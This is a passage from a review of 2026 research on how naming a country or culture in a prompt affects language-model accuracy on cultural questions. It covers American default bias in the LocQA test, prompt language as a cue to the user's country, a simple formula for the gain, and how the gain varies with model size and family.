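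Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7*, tried two prompts on several models, including Qwen2.5-72B. The generic prompt contained only an instruction to answer the question. The other described the question as being for someone living in a given region and specified the language of the reply. But some questions already named the region, such as "What sports do men like to watch the most in Ireland?" For questions like this, the comparison measures the effect of repeating the region's name and adding an instruction about language.

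Models tended to do better on multiple choice with the prompt that repeated the region, but often did better on short answers with the generic one. Al Ghussin and colleagues were also altering the models' internal activations, the main subject of their paper, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prompting.

Al Ghussin and colleagues attribute the result on short answers mainly to scoring. Ousidhoum and colleagues required a match with an answer from local people, after allowing for differences such as accents and word endings. They did not accept answers that were only similar in meaning, because a croissant and a piece of cake are different breakfasts. This matching rule penalizes a correct answer inside a long sentence. When Al Ghussin and colleagues asked for a popular snack at an amusement park in Azerbaijan, the generic prompt produced "Somsa/Samsa", a filled pastry. The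 other prompt produced a full sentence recommending pakhlava, a sweet pastry. The replies differ in content as well as length, so scoring may not be the only cause.

The organizers' baseline suggests that a strong model needs little extra prompting when the question names the region. GPT-4.1, with a simple instruction to give one concise answer, averaged 59.5% on the short-answer questions, the same as the highest-ranked team. But the teams used different models and methods, so this is weak evidence about the effect of prompt wording.

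### Naming the country in a detailed scenario

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) found that naming the country brought no improvement. They asked recent models to turn written situations into formal games that a planning program could use. Each game lists the people and machines involved, the actions open to them and the possible outcomes. Fourteen of the situations concern cultural norms. In one, a robot is arranging seats for a corporate dinner in Riyadh. The host wants men and women to sit together, but a staff member says the venue prefers to separate them.

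The researchers gave the models each situation with the country named and with it removed. An automated check scored from 0 to 1 how well each game included the expected elements and avoided unsupported ones. Naming the country lowered this score by 0.001 to 0.019 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3.8 27B. A separate score for agreement with a reference structure fell for three of the four, with the largest drop for Qwen (0.144), and rose by 0.010 for Llama. The paper also gives figures for DeepSeek V4 Flash, but that model's result without the country is an estimate based on the other four models.

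Djaffal and colleagues generated only one game for each combination of model, situation and prompt. Because sampling was random, a second game's score could have differed from the first by as much as these scores differ from each other. Llama also ran through different providers in the two conditions, and no human judges checked the scores. The study doesn't measure accuracy on questions with known answers, so it doesn't show that the gain on such questions is zero. But its situations describe the conflict between norms in detail, which leaves less for the country's name to add.

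### Comparison of the studies

The gain from naming the culture is generally smaller when the question already reveals more about it. But the studies also differ in their models, scoring and difficulty, and none compares the gain on the same questions with and without local details. Veselovsky and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison because they tested the same model on different types of question, and it gained far more on questions about cities than on CulturalBench questions.

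| Study | What the unframed question reveals | Frame added | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues, United States | Almost nothing, since English is used worldwide | Country | +16 to +43 points |
| Veselovsky and colleagues, other countries | Mainly the language | Country, with a switch to English | +7 to +68 points |
| Koto and colleagues, GPT-4 | Language and often a local custom or people | Country | +2.7 points |
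| Koto and colleagues, GPT-4 | The same | Province | +6.8 points |
| Sadallah and colleagues, GPT-4o | Language and often a local dish or custom | Region and country | +1.5 to +2.6 points |
| Chomphooyod and colleagues, two models | Often a local item or place, sometimes the language | Culture | −0.6 to +1.4 in F1 |
| Djaffal and colleagues, four models | A detailed situation, including the norms in conflict | Country | −0.019 to −0.001 on a scale of 0 to 1 |
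| Al Ghussin and colleagues, several models | The name of the region | Region again, with a reply language | Tended to be higher on multiple choice, often lower on short answers |

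## Which culture does a model assume when none is named?

The gain from naming a culture depends on which culture the model would otherwise assume. If a model already answers for Turkey when a user writes in Turkish, adding "I live in Turkey" changes little. The largest study of default cultures found that models often give American answers even in other languages, but they more often give the American answer alongside the local one than in place of it.

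### The LocQA test

Mor-Lan and colleagues from Google Research and two universities presented LocQA, a test of 44 questions, at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026. The questions include "What is the emergency phone number?" and "When does the fiscal year start?" More than half concern the state and public life, and the rest cover language, holidays, law and leisure.

Bilingual annotators translated the questions into 12 languages and wrote answers for each country where at least a million people speak the language natively. Spanish has 20 countries, English and French have seven each, and Hebrew, Hindi, Italian and Japanese have one each. The 12 languages give 49 combinations of language and country, with 2,156 answers in total. The United States, Canada and Switzerland each appear under two languages, so the test covers 46 countries.

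The translators had to keep each question ambiguous. In Hebrew, for example, they used the general word for parliament instead of "Knesset", which would have pointed to Israel.

Thirty-two models answered each question freely, with no instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged which of the known answers each reply offered as correct. When GPT-5-mini repeated the judging, the models' scores for American bias had a correlation of 0.99 with the original scores.

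### Measuring American bias

Simply counting American answers would overstate the bias, because some of them are coincident answers, like the drinking age of 21 in Indonesia. Mor-Lan and colleagues therefore subtract the share of American answers that would be right by coincidence. For one language, with a set of questions *Q* and a set of countries *C*, the measure is

US bias = (1/|*Q*|) Σ_q 1{U(q) ∈ M(q)} − (1/(|*Q*||*C*|)) Σ_q Σ_k 1{U(q) = A(q, k)}.

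Here U(q) is the American answer to question q, M(q) is the set of answers in the model's reply, and A(q, k) is the right answer in country k. The first term is the share of replies that include the American answer. The second is the share of countries speaking the language where that answer is right. For example, if it is right in 5 of the 20 Spanish-speaking countries, that question's expected share is 0.25. The researchers averaged the result over the 11 languages other than English, giving each language equal weight.

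American answers appeared in 50% of replies, compared with an expected 26%, so the average bias was 24 percentage points. The bias ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 42 points for Grok 4.

When a reply lists several answers, the score can rise even if the model does not favor the United States. A Spanish reply that gives 911 for Mexico and 112 for Spain counts fully as including the American answer, while the expected share counts only the fraction of countries that use 911.

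Replies with no usable answer have the opposite effect. The judge found neither a local answer nor the American one in 18.2% of replies, and the share ranged from 5% to 51% between models. Models that gave fewer usable answers tended to have lower bias scores. Leaving out these replies produced a similar ranking of models, with a correlation of 0.81 between the two rankings.

Mor-Lan and colleagues also sorted the American answers by how they related to the local ones:

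- In 17.5% of replies, the model gave the local answer and added the American one, as in the Korean reply that listed several countries' dialling codes.
- In 8.7%, the model preferred the option that matched the American answer over others that were valid for the language, as when it answered a Spanish question about the emergency number with just "911".
- In 6.5%, the American answer replaced the local one. When asked in French when the constitution was signed, one model gave the date of the United States Constitution.

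Another 1.4% compared the local answer with the United States. Most of the remaining American answers also matched a local answer. Models asked in another language were therefore much less likely than the 50% figure might suggest to give an American answer that was wrong everywhere the language is spoken.

The bias also varied by subject:

| Subject | Replies with the American answer | Expected by coincidence | Difference in points |
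|---|---|---|---|
| State and country | 40.6% | 10.3% | 30.4 |
| Language | 68.8% | 45.5% | 23.3 |
| Holidays and calendar | 66.6% | 47.2% | 19.5 |
| Leisure and culture | 38.2% | 31.1% | 7.1 |
| Law | 58.9% | 53.8% | 5.2 |

The low figures for law and leisure come from only three questions each. Two of the law questions, on jaywalking fines and pepper spray, have yes-or-no answers, so the American answer is often right elsewhere too, which makes a bias harder to detect.

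### Larger countries within one language

Even a model with no American bias has to choose between countries that share a language. Mor-Lan and colleagues scored each country by dividing its share of the matching answers in the models' replies by its share of the answers in the answer key. A score above 1 means the country's answers appear more often than expected.

In Spanish, the models favoured answers for the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina over those for Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In English, they favoured the United States over South Africa, New Zealand and Australia, and in French, they favoured France over Haiti, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Mali.

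Countries with more speakers of the language tended to score higher, by about 0.19 for every tenfold increase in speakers. This logarithmic relationship explained 41% of the variation between countries, compared with 14% for a linear one. Population leaves more than half of the variation unexplained, although Mor-Lan and colleagues call the models "demographic probability engines". Spain, for example, scored well despite having far fewer people than Mexico. The amount of text written about a country may matter more than its population, but the study didn't measure this.

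Models treated countries most unevenly on leisure and culture, where American bias was low. A model can therefore avoid the American answer and still be wrong for a user in a small country. Naming Honduras in a Spanish prompt could help a user there even if the model already avoids the American answer.

### Base and instruction-tuned models

To see how training affects these defaults, Mor-Lan and colleagues compared base models of 4 to 72 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions. They put three solved examples before each question so that the base models would answer in the right format. The examples, such as "What is 2+2?", had the same answers everywhere, so they didn't hint at a country.

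In every model family, the instruction-tuned versions had a higher American bias than the base versions. They tended to treat countries that share a language more evenly. (The American bias was also higher in larger models of both types.)

The researchers suggest that American bias and even treatment of countries both increased because tuned models list more answers. They counted the different valid answers in each reply and found that tuning increased the number for every model. Models with larger increases also had larger rises in American bias (correlation 0.95). The correlation with more even treatment of countries was weaker (0.47) and could have been due to chance.

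On this account, a base model usually gives one local answer, while a tuned model covers several places, including the United States, to be helpful. Tuning may therefore make models mention the United States more often without making them more likely to assume that the user is American.

How the judge counted answers may account for part of the 0.95 correlation. It checked only for the American answer and answers from countries that speak the prompt's language. For a Japanese prompt, it would record just the Japanese and American answers, even if the reply also listed the rules in China and France. The results therefore show that tuned models often include America in their lists, but not that they include it more often than other foreign countries.

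### When the prompt states the place

Mor-Lan and colleagues then repeated the questions with a label such as "Locale: Mexico" in front. More accurate models tended to give the American answer in a larger share of their errors. The correlation was 0.49 across all 32 models and 0.64 among those with more than 70% accuracy. The second correlation was significant at p < 0.001, which requires more than 20 models, so most of the 32 must have exceeded 70%.

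The researchers conclude that American bias persists in capable models and isn't just a fallback when knowledge is missing. But American errors can make up a larger share of a model's errors and still be fewer in number. For example, a model that gets 60% of questions right, with 20% of its errors American, makes eight American errors per 100 questions. If another model gets 90% right, it makes only four, even with 40% of its errors American.

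Some of these errors may have other causes. On a yes-or-no question where the local and American answers differ, the only possible wrong answer is the American one. The judge also counted the American answer even if a reply mentioned it only for comparison. The test shows that some American answers remain when the place is named, but not how many of them come from assuming the wrong country.

### Does the prompt's language set the default?

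In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) found that the country models assumed by default changed sharply with the language of the prompt. They gave seven models 60 short prompts in English and Chinese about laws and public services, such as "Legal protections against discrimination", without naming a country. A bilingual annotator labelled which country's rules each reply mainly used. A second person relabelled 150 of the 2,520 replies and agreed on 83%.

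The researchers tried several instructions, including one that told the model to give a single answer. Averaged over the seven models, the results were:

| Rules used in the reply | English, no instruction | English, single answer | Chinese, no instruction | Chinese, single answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.6% | 74.5% | 0.9% | 2.4% |
| China | 3.6% | 0.7% | 51.0% | 53.3% |
| Another country or region | 1.2% | 15.9% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
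| Several countries | 46.2% | 0.5% | 12.4% | 0.5% |
| General principles only | 25.5% | 8.3% | 35.5% | 42.9% |

Models developed in the United States and models developed in China both showed this pattern. When told to give a single answer, the Chinese-developed models used American rules in 81.1% of their English replies.

American rules were almost absent from the Chinese replies, despite the American bias in LocQA. The results may differ because Wang and Suresh recorded the main set of rules in each reply, while Mor-Lan and colleagues counted any American answer that a reply presented as correct. LocQA also averages over 11 languages, and China is by far the largest Chinese-speaking country.

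In English, about 72% of replies compared several countries or described general principles when the prompt didn't instruct the model to give a single answer. Adding that instruction tripled the share of replies that used American rules. A multiple-choice test also forces a choice, so it may reveal a default that would not appear in an ordinary reply.

Exam questions provide further evidence that the language of a prompt helps set which culture a model assumes. In *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) collected questions in 91 languages and identified those whose answers vary by place, such as questions about speed limits and voting ages. When these questions were translated into English, which removes a clue to the country, accuracy fell from 75.9% to 67.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, from 77.7% to 69.7% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and from 76.2% to 71.6% for GPT-5.5.

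Some of this drop could come from translation, since the three models also lost 1.0, 5.6 and 2.7 points on questions with the same answer everywhere. Subtracting these losses leaves drops of 7.2, 2.4 and 1.9 points, part of which may come from models applying the wrong country's rules in English. But accuracy also fell by 6 to 12 points on questions that already concern a particular place and test facts found mainly in local sources. The original language may therefore help models recall local facts as well as identify the country.

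Romanou and colleagues excluded place-dependent questions from their analysis of missing knowledge, because a wrong answer may mean only that the model assumed the wrong country.

### Defaults in ordinary use

A model's default culture can differ from one question to another. Miao and colleagues asked models to guess the country of a user who gave no clues. Most replies gave no guess, but the United States was the most common country among those that did. When the same models described a measurement in a picture, they mostly used metric units, which are not the usual ones in the United States. So a model may guess that a user is American and still not answer as an American would expect.

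The frequency of units in training text doesn't easily explain this result. Miao and colleagues searched large web collections and found metric and imperial units of size about equally often, but about 70% of the units of speed were imperial.

American defaults also appear in ordinary conversations, though less often than in tests designed to be ambiguous. In *WildSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on real questions that people had asked chatbots in English. The models assumed American laws, institutions or norms, without any sign that the user wanted them, in about 9% of replies without web search and 13% with it.

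Many of these questions, such as one about foods high in protein, have much the same answer everywhere. Others already name a country. The rate would probably be higher if it covered only questions whose answers depend on a place they don't name.

A model could avoid a default by asking which country the user means, but older models rarely did this. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on questions with several possible meanings. Some answers depended on place, such as the start date of a television series, which differed between the United States and Britain. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognized 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When simply asked to answer, the Claude models sought clarification most often, but in at most about 5% of cases.

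The models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so the first figure overstates how reliably they recognized ambiguity. Still, the results show that models that can notice ambiguity don't necessarily ask the user to resolve it.

### A simple formula for the gain

A simple formula shows how these defaults affect the gain. It is an illustration and doesn't come from any of the studies. Let *s* be the probability that the model adopts the intended culture when the prompt doesn't name one. Let *K* be its accuracy once the culture is fixed, and *c* the probability that an answer for another culture is also right. Then

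unframed accuracy = *sK* + (1 − *s*)*c*.

The first part covers questions where the model adopts the intended culture, and the second covers coincident answers. If naming the culture always makes the model adopt it, framed accuracy is *K*, and

gain = *K* − [*sK* + (1 − *s*)*c*] = (1 − *s*)(*K* − *c*).

For example, suppose a model adopts the intended culture 40% of the time, answers 90% of questions correctly once it has done so, and is right by coincidence 25% of the time otherwise. Its unframed accuracy is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.51. Naming the culture raises this to 0.9, a gain of 39 points. Changing the model's knowledge or its default gives quite different results:

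| *K* | *s* | *c* | Unframed accuracy | Framed accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 51% | 90% | 39 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 35% | 50% | 15 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 77% | 90% | 13 |

The value of 0.25 for *c* is close to 26%, the share of American answers expected to be right by coincidence in LocQA. The other values are invented.

The second and third models have similar gains for opposite reasons. The second has much less knowledge of the culture, while the third usually assumes the right culture when none is named. A small gain alone doesn't show whether a model lacks knowledge or is good at inferring the culture. Framed accuracy helps to distinguish the two.

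The gain also depends on how often the default culture's answer matches the correct one. Suppose the first model's default is American. Setting *c* to LocQA's expected share of matching answers for questions about the state (10.3%) gives a gain of 48 points, while using the share for law (53.8%) gives 22 points, even though the model's knowledge and its ability to infer the culture are the same in both cases.

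The formula also gives a negative gain if *K* is smaller than *c*. This could happen if a model knows little about the named culture but its usual answer often happens to be correct for that culture.

### Where the formula breaks down

The formula rests on two assumptions that may not hold, that the intended culture is clear and that naming it always works. People may disagree about the right answer to an ambiguous question, and models may ignore the culture named in the prompt, as some answers to Resck and colleagues' nationality prompts suggest.

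If the model adopts the named culture with probability *f*, the gain becomes

gain = (*f* − *s*)(*K* − *c*).

For the first model in the table, lowering *f* from 1 to 0.8 reduces the gain from 39 to 26 points and framed accuracy to 77%. Even framed accuracy can therefore underestimate what a model knows.

Another assumption is that the model answers for exactly one culture. Miao and colleagues use a more general equation that adds up the possible answers for every background a user might have, weighted by how likely each background is:

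P(*y* | *X*) = Σ_B P(*y* | *X*, *B*) P(*B* | *X*).

Here *X* is the conversation, *B* is a possible background and *y* is an answer. The simpler formula groups together all backgrounds except the intended one. The general formula is more realistic when several countries are plausible, but neither formula allows for a reply that lists several answers.

The marking rule can then change the gain. Suppose 20% of the first model's unframed replies are lists that include the right answer, and the rest follow the formula. Accepting the lists as correct would give an unframed accuracy of about 61% and a gain of 29 points, while rejecting them would give about 41% and a gain of 49 points.

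Multiple-choice questions rule out such lists, but a model that adopts the local culture half the time can get the same scores as one that never does. Suppose each question has a local option and an American one, and the model scores 50% unframed and 100% framed. If it chooses the American option whenever it fails to adopt the local culture, *c* is 0 and *s* is 0.5. If it guesses at random instead, *c* is 0.5 and *s* is 0. Gemma-2-9B's scores on Veselovsky and colleagues' city questions (46.6% and 100%) are close to this example.

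The formula also treats *K* as unaffected by the wording of the prompt, but the added words might help the model retrieve a fact or make one option easier to guess. Either effect would increase the gain without any change in the default culture.

Finally, *s* and *K* may be related, because a model may adopt a culture more readily on topics where it knows the local facts well. Suppose a model always adopts the intended culture on half the questions and answers them all correctly. On the other half, it never adopts that culture unprompted but would get 80% right if the prompt named it. With *c* at 0.25, the actual gain is 27.5 points, but the formula gives 32.5 when applied to the averages (*s* = 0.5 and *K* = 0.9). Researchers can reduce this error by calculating the gain separately for different kinds of question.

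## How does the gain change with model size and model family?

Larger models usually contain more information about a culture, so naming it in the prompt can raise their accuracy more. But they are also usually better at inferring which culture a user means without the name, which reduces the gain. Larger models gain less than smaller ones on Veselovsky and colleagues' questions, but tend to gain more on Koto and colleagues' questions about Indonesian customs.

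### Two opposite trends

Veselovsky and colleagues found that the explicit–implicit gap, averaged over five countries, was 35 points for Gemma-2-9B and 22 for Gemma-2-27B. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1, it was 37 points at 8 billion parameters and 20 at 70 billion.

The fall comes mainly from the countries where the unframed question is in the local language. Excluding the United States, Gemma's average gap falls from 34.5 points to about 20, and Llama's from 36 to 14. On the American questions, which are always in English, Gemma's gap falls only from 35 to 29, and Llama's rises from 39 to 43. Llama's rise could easily be chance, since the margin of error on a single country's score is typically 2 to 4 points.

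Koto and colleagues found that naming the province helped larger models more on IndoCulture's multiple-choice questions. It didn't raise accuracy for BLOOMZ-560M, a small multilingual model, but it added 2.3 points for Llama-3-8B Instruct, 4.8 for Llama-3-70B Instruct and 6.8 for GPT-4.

The evidence for this trend comes mostly from Llama 3 and the OpenAI models. The four sizes of BLOOMZ, from 560 million to 7 billion parameters, gained 0.0, 0.0, 2.2 and 1.0 points. In another multilingual family, mT0, the change ranged from −1.5 to +0.9 points over five sizes, and the largest model lost 0.6. One point on this test is about 24 questions, so most of these differences are too small to interpret.

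### How both trends can be true

The formula from the previous section helps to reconcile these results:

gain = (1 − *s*)(*K* − *c*).

The gain depends on how often the model adopts the intended culture when the prompt doesn't name it (*s*), its accuracy once the culture is fixed (*K*), and its accuracy otherwise (*c*). A higher *K* raises the gain and a higher *s* lowers it, so if moving to a larger model halves 1 − *s*, the gain rises only if *K* − *c* more than doubles.

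Rearranging the formula gives a rough estimate of *s* from published scores:

*s* = (unframed accuracy − *c*) / (framed accuracy − *c*).

The table sets *c* at the chance level, which is 50% for Veselovsky and colleagues' two-option questions and 33.3% for IndoCulture. The estimates of *s* are illustrative and don't come from either study.

| Questions | Model | Unframed | Framed | *K* − *c* | Estimated *s* |
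|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five countries | Gemma 2 9B | 60.4% | 88.1% | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Five countries | Gemma 2 27B | 72.7% | 87.8% | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Five countries | Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 55.5% | 89.8% | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Five countries | Llama 3.1 70B, tuned | 73.9% | 88.0% | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| IndoCulture | Llama 3 8B, tuned | 56.7% | 59.0% | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| IndoCulture | Llama 3 70B, tuned | 68.5% | 73.3% | 0.40 | 0.88 |
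| IndoCulture | GPT-4 | 69.1% | 75.9% | 0.43 | 0.84 |

On the five-country questions, the small models already score close to 90% once the prompt names the country. The larger ones do no better on framed prompts, but they choose the local answer more often on unframed ones, so the gain shrinks. (These average scores give gaps 2 to 7 points smaller than the country-by-country figures, but they fall with size in the same way.)

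IndoCulture's questions are in Indonesian and often mention a local people or custom, so even the 8-billion-parameter model has a high estimated *s*. The larger models know more of the customs, which raises *K* and therefore the gain. Their estimated *s* is slightly lower, perhaps because they know more customs found in only one province, where the place name helps most, or because they make better use of the name. The scores can't separate these explanations.

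The estimates of *s* depend on *c*. If a model always picks the American option when it fails to adopt the local culture, *c* is 0 for the five-country questions. The estimates of *s* still rise in that case, from 0.69 to 0.83 for Gemma and from 0.62 to 0.84 for Llama.

A more serious problem is that the language usually changes along with the frame. If a small model reads Bengali or Turkish poorly, its errors on the unframed questions will make the formula's estimate of *s* too low. The gap may therefore fall with size partly because larger models read these languages better. The American questions avoid this problem, and on those the gap doesn't consistently fall with size.

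Other work supports the idea that *K* rises with size. *CultureForest* (2026), which tests reasoning about cultural norms, found that larger models in the Qwen3.5 family scored higher, even on questions where they lacked the relevant knowledge. A higher *K* can therefore reflect better reasoning as well as more stored facts. The study did not measure the gain from naming a culture.

The evidence on *s* is less consistent. Mor-Lan and colleagues found more American bias in larger models, and they argue against assuming that larger models will represent cultures better. But they counted an American answer even when the reply also gave the local one, so a larger model could adopt the local culture more often and still mention the United States more often. A two-option question allows only one answer, so it would show only the improvement.

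### When the question gives no hint of the country

If a question contains no clue to the culture, a larger model has little from which to infer it, so its main advantage is knowledge. The formula then predicts that the gain grows with model size. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. Its test, CultureLens, describes 9,261 everyday situations in English, drawn from an online guide to customs in 75 countries. In one, a guest at a birthday party hands the host a wrapped present, and the model must say what the host should do. The documented answer for Indonesia is to set the present aside and open it later.

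The researchers asked each question with and without the country's name. Models either chose between two options or wrote free-form advice, which two other language models compared with the documented custom.

| Model | Two options, unframed | Two options, framed | Gain | Free advice, unframed | Free advice, framed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.9% | 75.6% | 5.7 | 43.7% | 58.2% | 14.5 |
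| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 83.7% | 5.9 | 40.4% | 63.2% | 22.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 75.9% | 87.3% | 11.4 | 51.9% | 74.5% | 22.6 |

On questions with two answer options, Qwen scored slightly below Gemma when the prompt named no country and above it when the prompt named one. Qwen's larger gain therefore comes from better answers when the prompt names a country, as the formula predicts. But when the models gave free-form advice, their gains were almost equal, although Qwen has more than twice as many parameters.

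The largest of these models is also the newest, and each comes from a different company, so the comparison can't show whether size, age or training explains Qwen's results.

The answer format affected the gain more than the choice of model did. The three models gained about 9 to 17 points more when they gave free-form advice than when they chose between two options. A random guess between two options is right half the time, so models can often pick the right behaviour without knowing which country is meant. Gains for different models are comparable only if the models answered in the same format.

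### Models that score at chance

If a model's framed accuracy is no better than chance, *K* equals *c* and the formula gives a gain of zero for any value of *s*. For example, BLOOMZ-560M scored 32.5% on IndoCulture both with and without the province, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. Its zero gain doesn't show that it had correctly assumed the province.

Such floor effects are common on ArabCulture, where each question also has three options. Of the 34 models that Sadallah and colleagues tested with English instructions, nine scored between 34.1% and 35.2% when the prompt named no place. Several scored exactly 34.3%, and some kept that score with every version of the prompt. Most likely, they chose the same letter every time and that letter was correct for 34.3% of the items.

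A model can score no better than guessing even if it knows the customs. Llama-3-70B Instruct scored 34.3% on ArabCulture with English instructions and 47.1% with Arabic ones, while Gemma-2-9B scored 58.7% with English instructions and 34.4% with Arabic ones. The questions were the same, so the instructions must have affected whether these models could answer in the required format.

Sadallah and colleagues interpret the low scores of several reasoning models, including two derived from DeepSeek-R1, as a sign that cultural reasoning differs from reasoning in mathematics and programming. But their method takes the most probable letter as the answer, so these models may have scored poorly because they couldn't write out their working first, as they normally do and as their main strength requires.

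Poor knowledge also limits the gain on questions where guessing rarely works. *Common to Whom?* (2026) tested models on customs that differ between regions of India, and the models reached only 13.4% to 20.9% accuracy with the region named. Accuracy without the region can't be below zero, so naming it could not have raised any of these models' scores by more than 21 points. Without the region, the models chose answers from Central and North India 30% to 40% more often than expected. They clearly favored those regions by default, but correcting this would bring only a limited gain.

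### No steady trend on ArabCulture

ArabCulture shows no steady relationship between size and gain, even above the floor. The table gives the results for the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, the family with the most sizes in the study.

| Parameters | English instructions, no place | Region and country named | Change in points | Arabic instructions, no place | Region and country named | Change in points |
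|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 53.1% | 48.8% | −4.3 | 51.6% | 39.3% | −12.3 |
| 14 billion | 67.7% | 69.3% | +1.6 | 52.2% | 59.5% | +7.3 |
| 32 billion | 75.2% | 76.5% | +1.3 | 70.7% | 76.3% | +5.6 |
| 72 billion | 80.1% | 80.0% | −0.1 | 61.5% | 65.4% | +3.9 |

From 14 billion parameters upwards, the gain shrinks with size in both languages, perhaps because the larger models already infer the place from the question. GPT-4o, the most accurate model in the study, fits this explanation, since its small gain with English instructions corresponds to an *s* of about 0.97.

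Other results in the table fit this explanation less well. With Arabic instructions and no place named, the 72-billion-parameter model scored nine points below the 32-billion-parameter one, although it did better with English instructions. A change in the assumed culture also doesn't easily explain the smallest model's 12-point loss. The added Arabic words more likely disrupted how it chose among the answer letters.

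The two sizes of Gemma 2 can be compared more directly, because Veselovsky and colleagues and Sadallah and colleagues both tested the instruction-tuned versions. On the five-country questions, the gap was 13 points smaller for the larger model. On ArabCulture with English instructions, naming the region and country lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 1.7 points and raised the larger model's by 2.6. How the gain changes with size therefore depends on the models, the questions and how researchers ask them.

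### Multilingual and regional models

Developers have built some models for many languages or for one region. Naming the culture might help these models less, because they may recognize the user's culture without the name, or more, because they may have learned more about that culture.

The multilingual Aya Expanse 8B has an average gap of 30 points over the five countries, compared with 35 for Gemma-2-9B and 37 for the tuned Llama-3.1-8B. Without Bangladesh, where Aya did unusually badly in Bengali, its average falls to 20 points, while the other two stay at about 35. This suggests that Aya is better than models of similar size at using French, Russian or Turkish as a clue to the country. But its framed accuracy was the lowest of all seven models, at 76%, which limits how much it could gain.

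On ArabCulture, the effect of naming the region and country varies greatly among models built for Arabic. It raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter ALLaM by 5.2 points with English instructions and 4.4 with Arabic ones. It lowered the accuracy of the 30-billion-parameter Jais-v3 Chat by 6.1 points with English instructions but raised it by 4.5 with Arabic ones. SILMA gained 0.5 points with instructions in either language.

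ALLaM's gain is fairly convincing because it barely changes with the language of the instructions. The only other model to gain more than four points with both instruction languages was the base version of Qwen2.5 14B, which is not an Arabic model. A focus on Arabic is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a large gain.

The results for Jais-v3 Chat are much less reliable because multiple choice misses much of what the model can answer, which makes it a poor way to measure the effect of a place name. When Sadallah and colleagues had the model explain its answers to 200 questions in Arabic and checked them by hand, it got 72% right, compared with 40% on multiple choice.

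IndoCulture tested both Llama-2-7B and Merak, a 7-billion-parameter Indonesian model that Koto and colleagues describe as a version of Llama 2 with further training. Naming the province lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 40.5% to 38.8% but raised Merak's from 51.9% to 53.2%. The Indonesian training appears to have added 11.4 points of accuracy when the province was not named, while the gain from naming it differs by only three points between the two models.

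Model families also differ in how often they answer. When the prompt named no country, GPT-4o gave no valid answer to 64% of Veselovsky and colleagues' city questions and 32% of their name questions, while the Gemma and Llama models almost always answered. Counting refusals as errors would enlarge GPT-4o's gap, even though it is reasonable to decline to say where a stranger lives.

It isn't clear how the researchers counted refusals. If GPT-4o had refused at these rates in every language and each refusal had counted as an error, its unframed accuracy would have been at most about 70%, but they report 77.6%. They may have left some refusals out of the average, or the rates may apply mainly to English, where the model refused more often.

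### Base and instruction-tuned models

Veselovsky and colleagues tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of one model, Llama-3.1-8B. The average gaps were similar, at 39 points for the base model and 37 for the tuned one, but the results for individual countries differed. The tuned model's gap was 24 points smaller for Turkey and 21 smaller for France, but 24 points larger for Russia and 23 larger for the United States. Tuning may not be the only cause of these differences, because the researchers gave only the base model two solved examples before each question.

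IndoCulture includes base and tuned versions of four models, two from Llama 2 and two from Llama 3. On multiple-choice questions, naming the province raised the tuned version's accuracy by 0.7 to 2.1 points more than the base version's in every pair. When Koto and colleagues instead compared the probabilities of full sentences, the two versions gained about the same in three pairs, and in the fourth, Llama-3-8B, the base version gained 2.4 points and the tuned one 0.4. Tuning may therefore help a model use a place name in a multiple-choice question without improving its knowledge of the place.

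The four pairs of base and tuned Qwen2.5 models show no consistent pattern on ArabCulture. With English instructions, the change in accuracy from adding the place to the prompt was less favorable for the tuned version than for the base version at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, but more favorable at 72 billion.

### Limits of the comparisons

No study isolates the effect of size. Veselovsky and colleagues tested only two sizes each of Gemma and Llama, too few to tell whether the gap falls steadily or levels off. Developers may also change the training data or methods between sizes. Sadallah and colleagues use such differences to explain why larger models don't always do better than smaller ones from other families. Even within the Arabic AceGPT-v2 family, the 32-billion-parameter chat model scored 79.7% with English instructions and no place named, while the 70-billion-parameter one scored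 61.9%.

No published study appears to report how the gain changes with size among the strongest models of 2026. Arif and colleagues tested only open models with up to 27 billion parameters. Djaffal and colleagues included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, but only one version from each family. Companies often keep model sizes secret, so researchers may only be able to compare a company's cheaper and more expensive versions.

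Mor-Lan and colleagues may already have the data for a better comparison of model sizes and families. Their 32 models include three sizes of Gemma 3, four sizes of Qwen 3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked every model the same questions with and without a stated place, but published accuracy only for the prompts that stated one. Calculating the gain would also require a rule for marking replies that list answers for several countries when the prompt states no place.

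## Does the gain come from the culture named or from other effects of the added words?

A sentence such as "I live in Turkey" identifies the country the user means, but it also makes the prompt longer and may lead the model to answer a question it would otherwise refuse. It can also make one option easier to pick, even if the model has no information about the custom. The available controls suggest that these other effects explain little of the largest gains, though they could account for much of a gain of only a few points.

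### Irrelevant details as placebos

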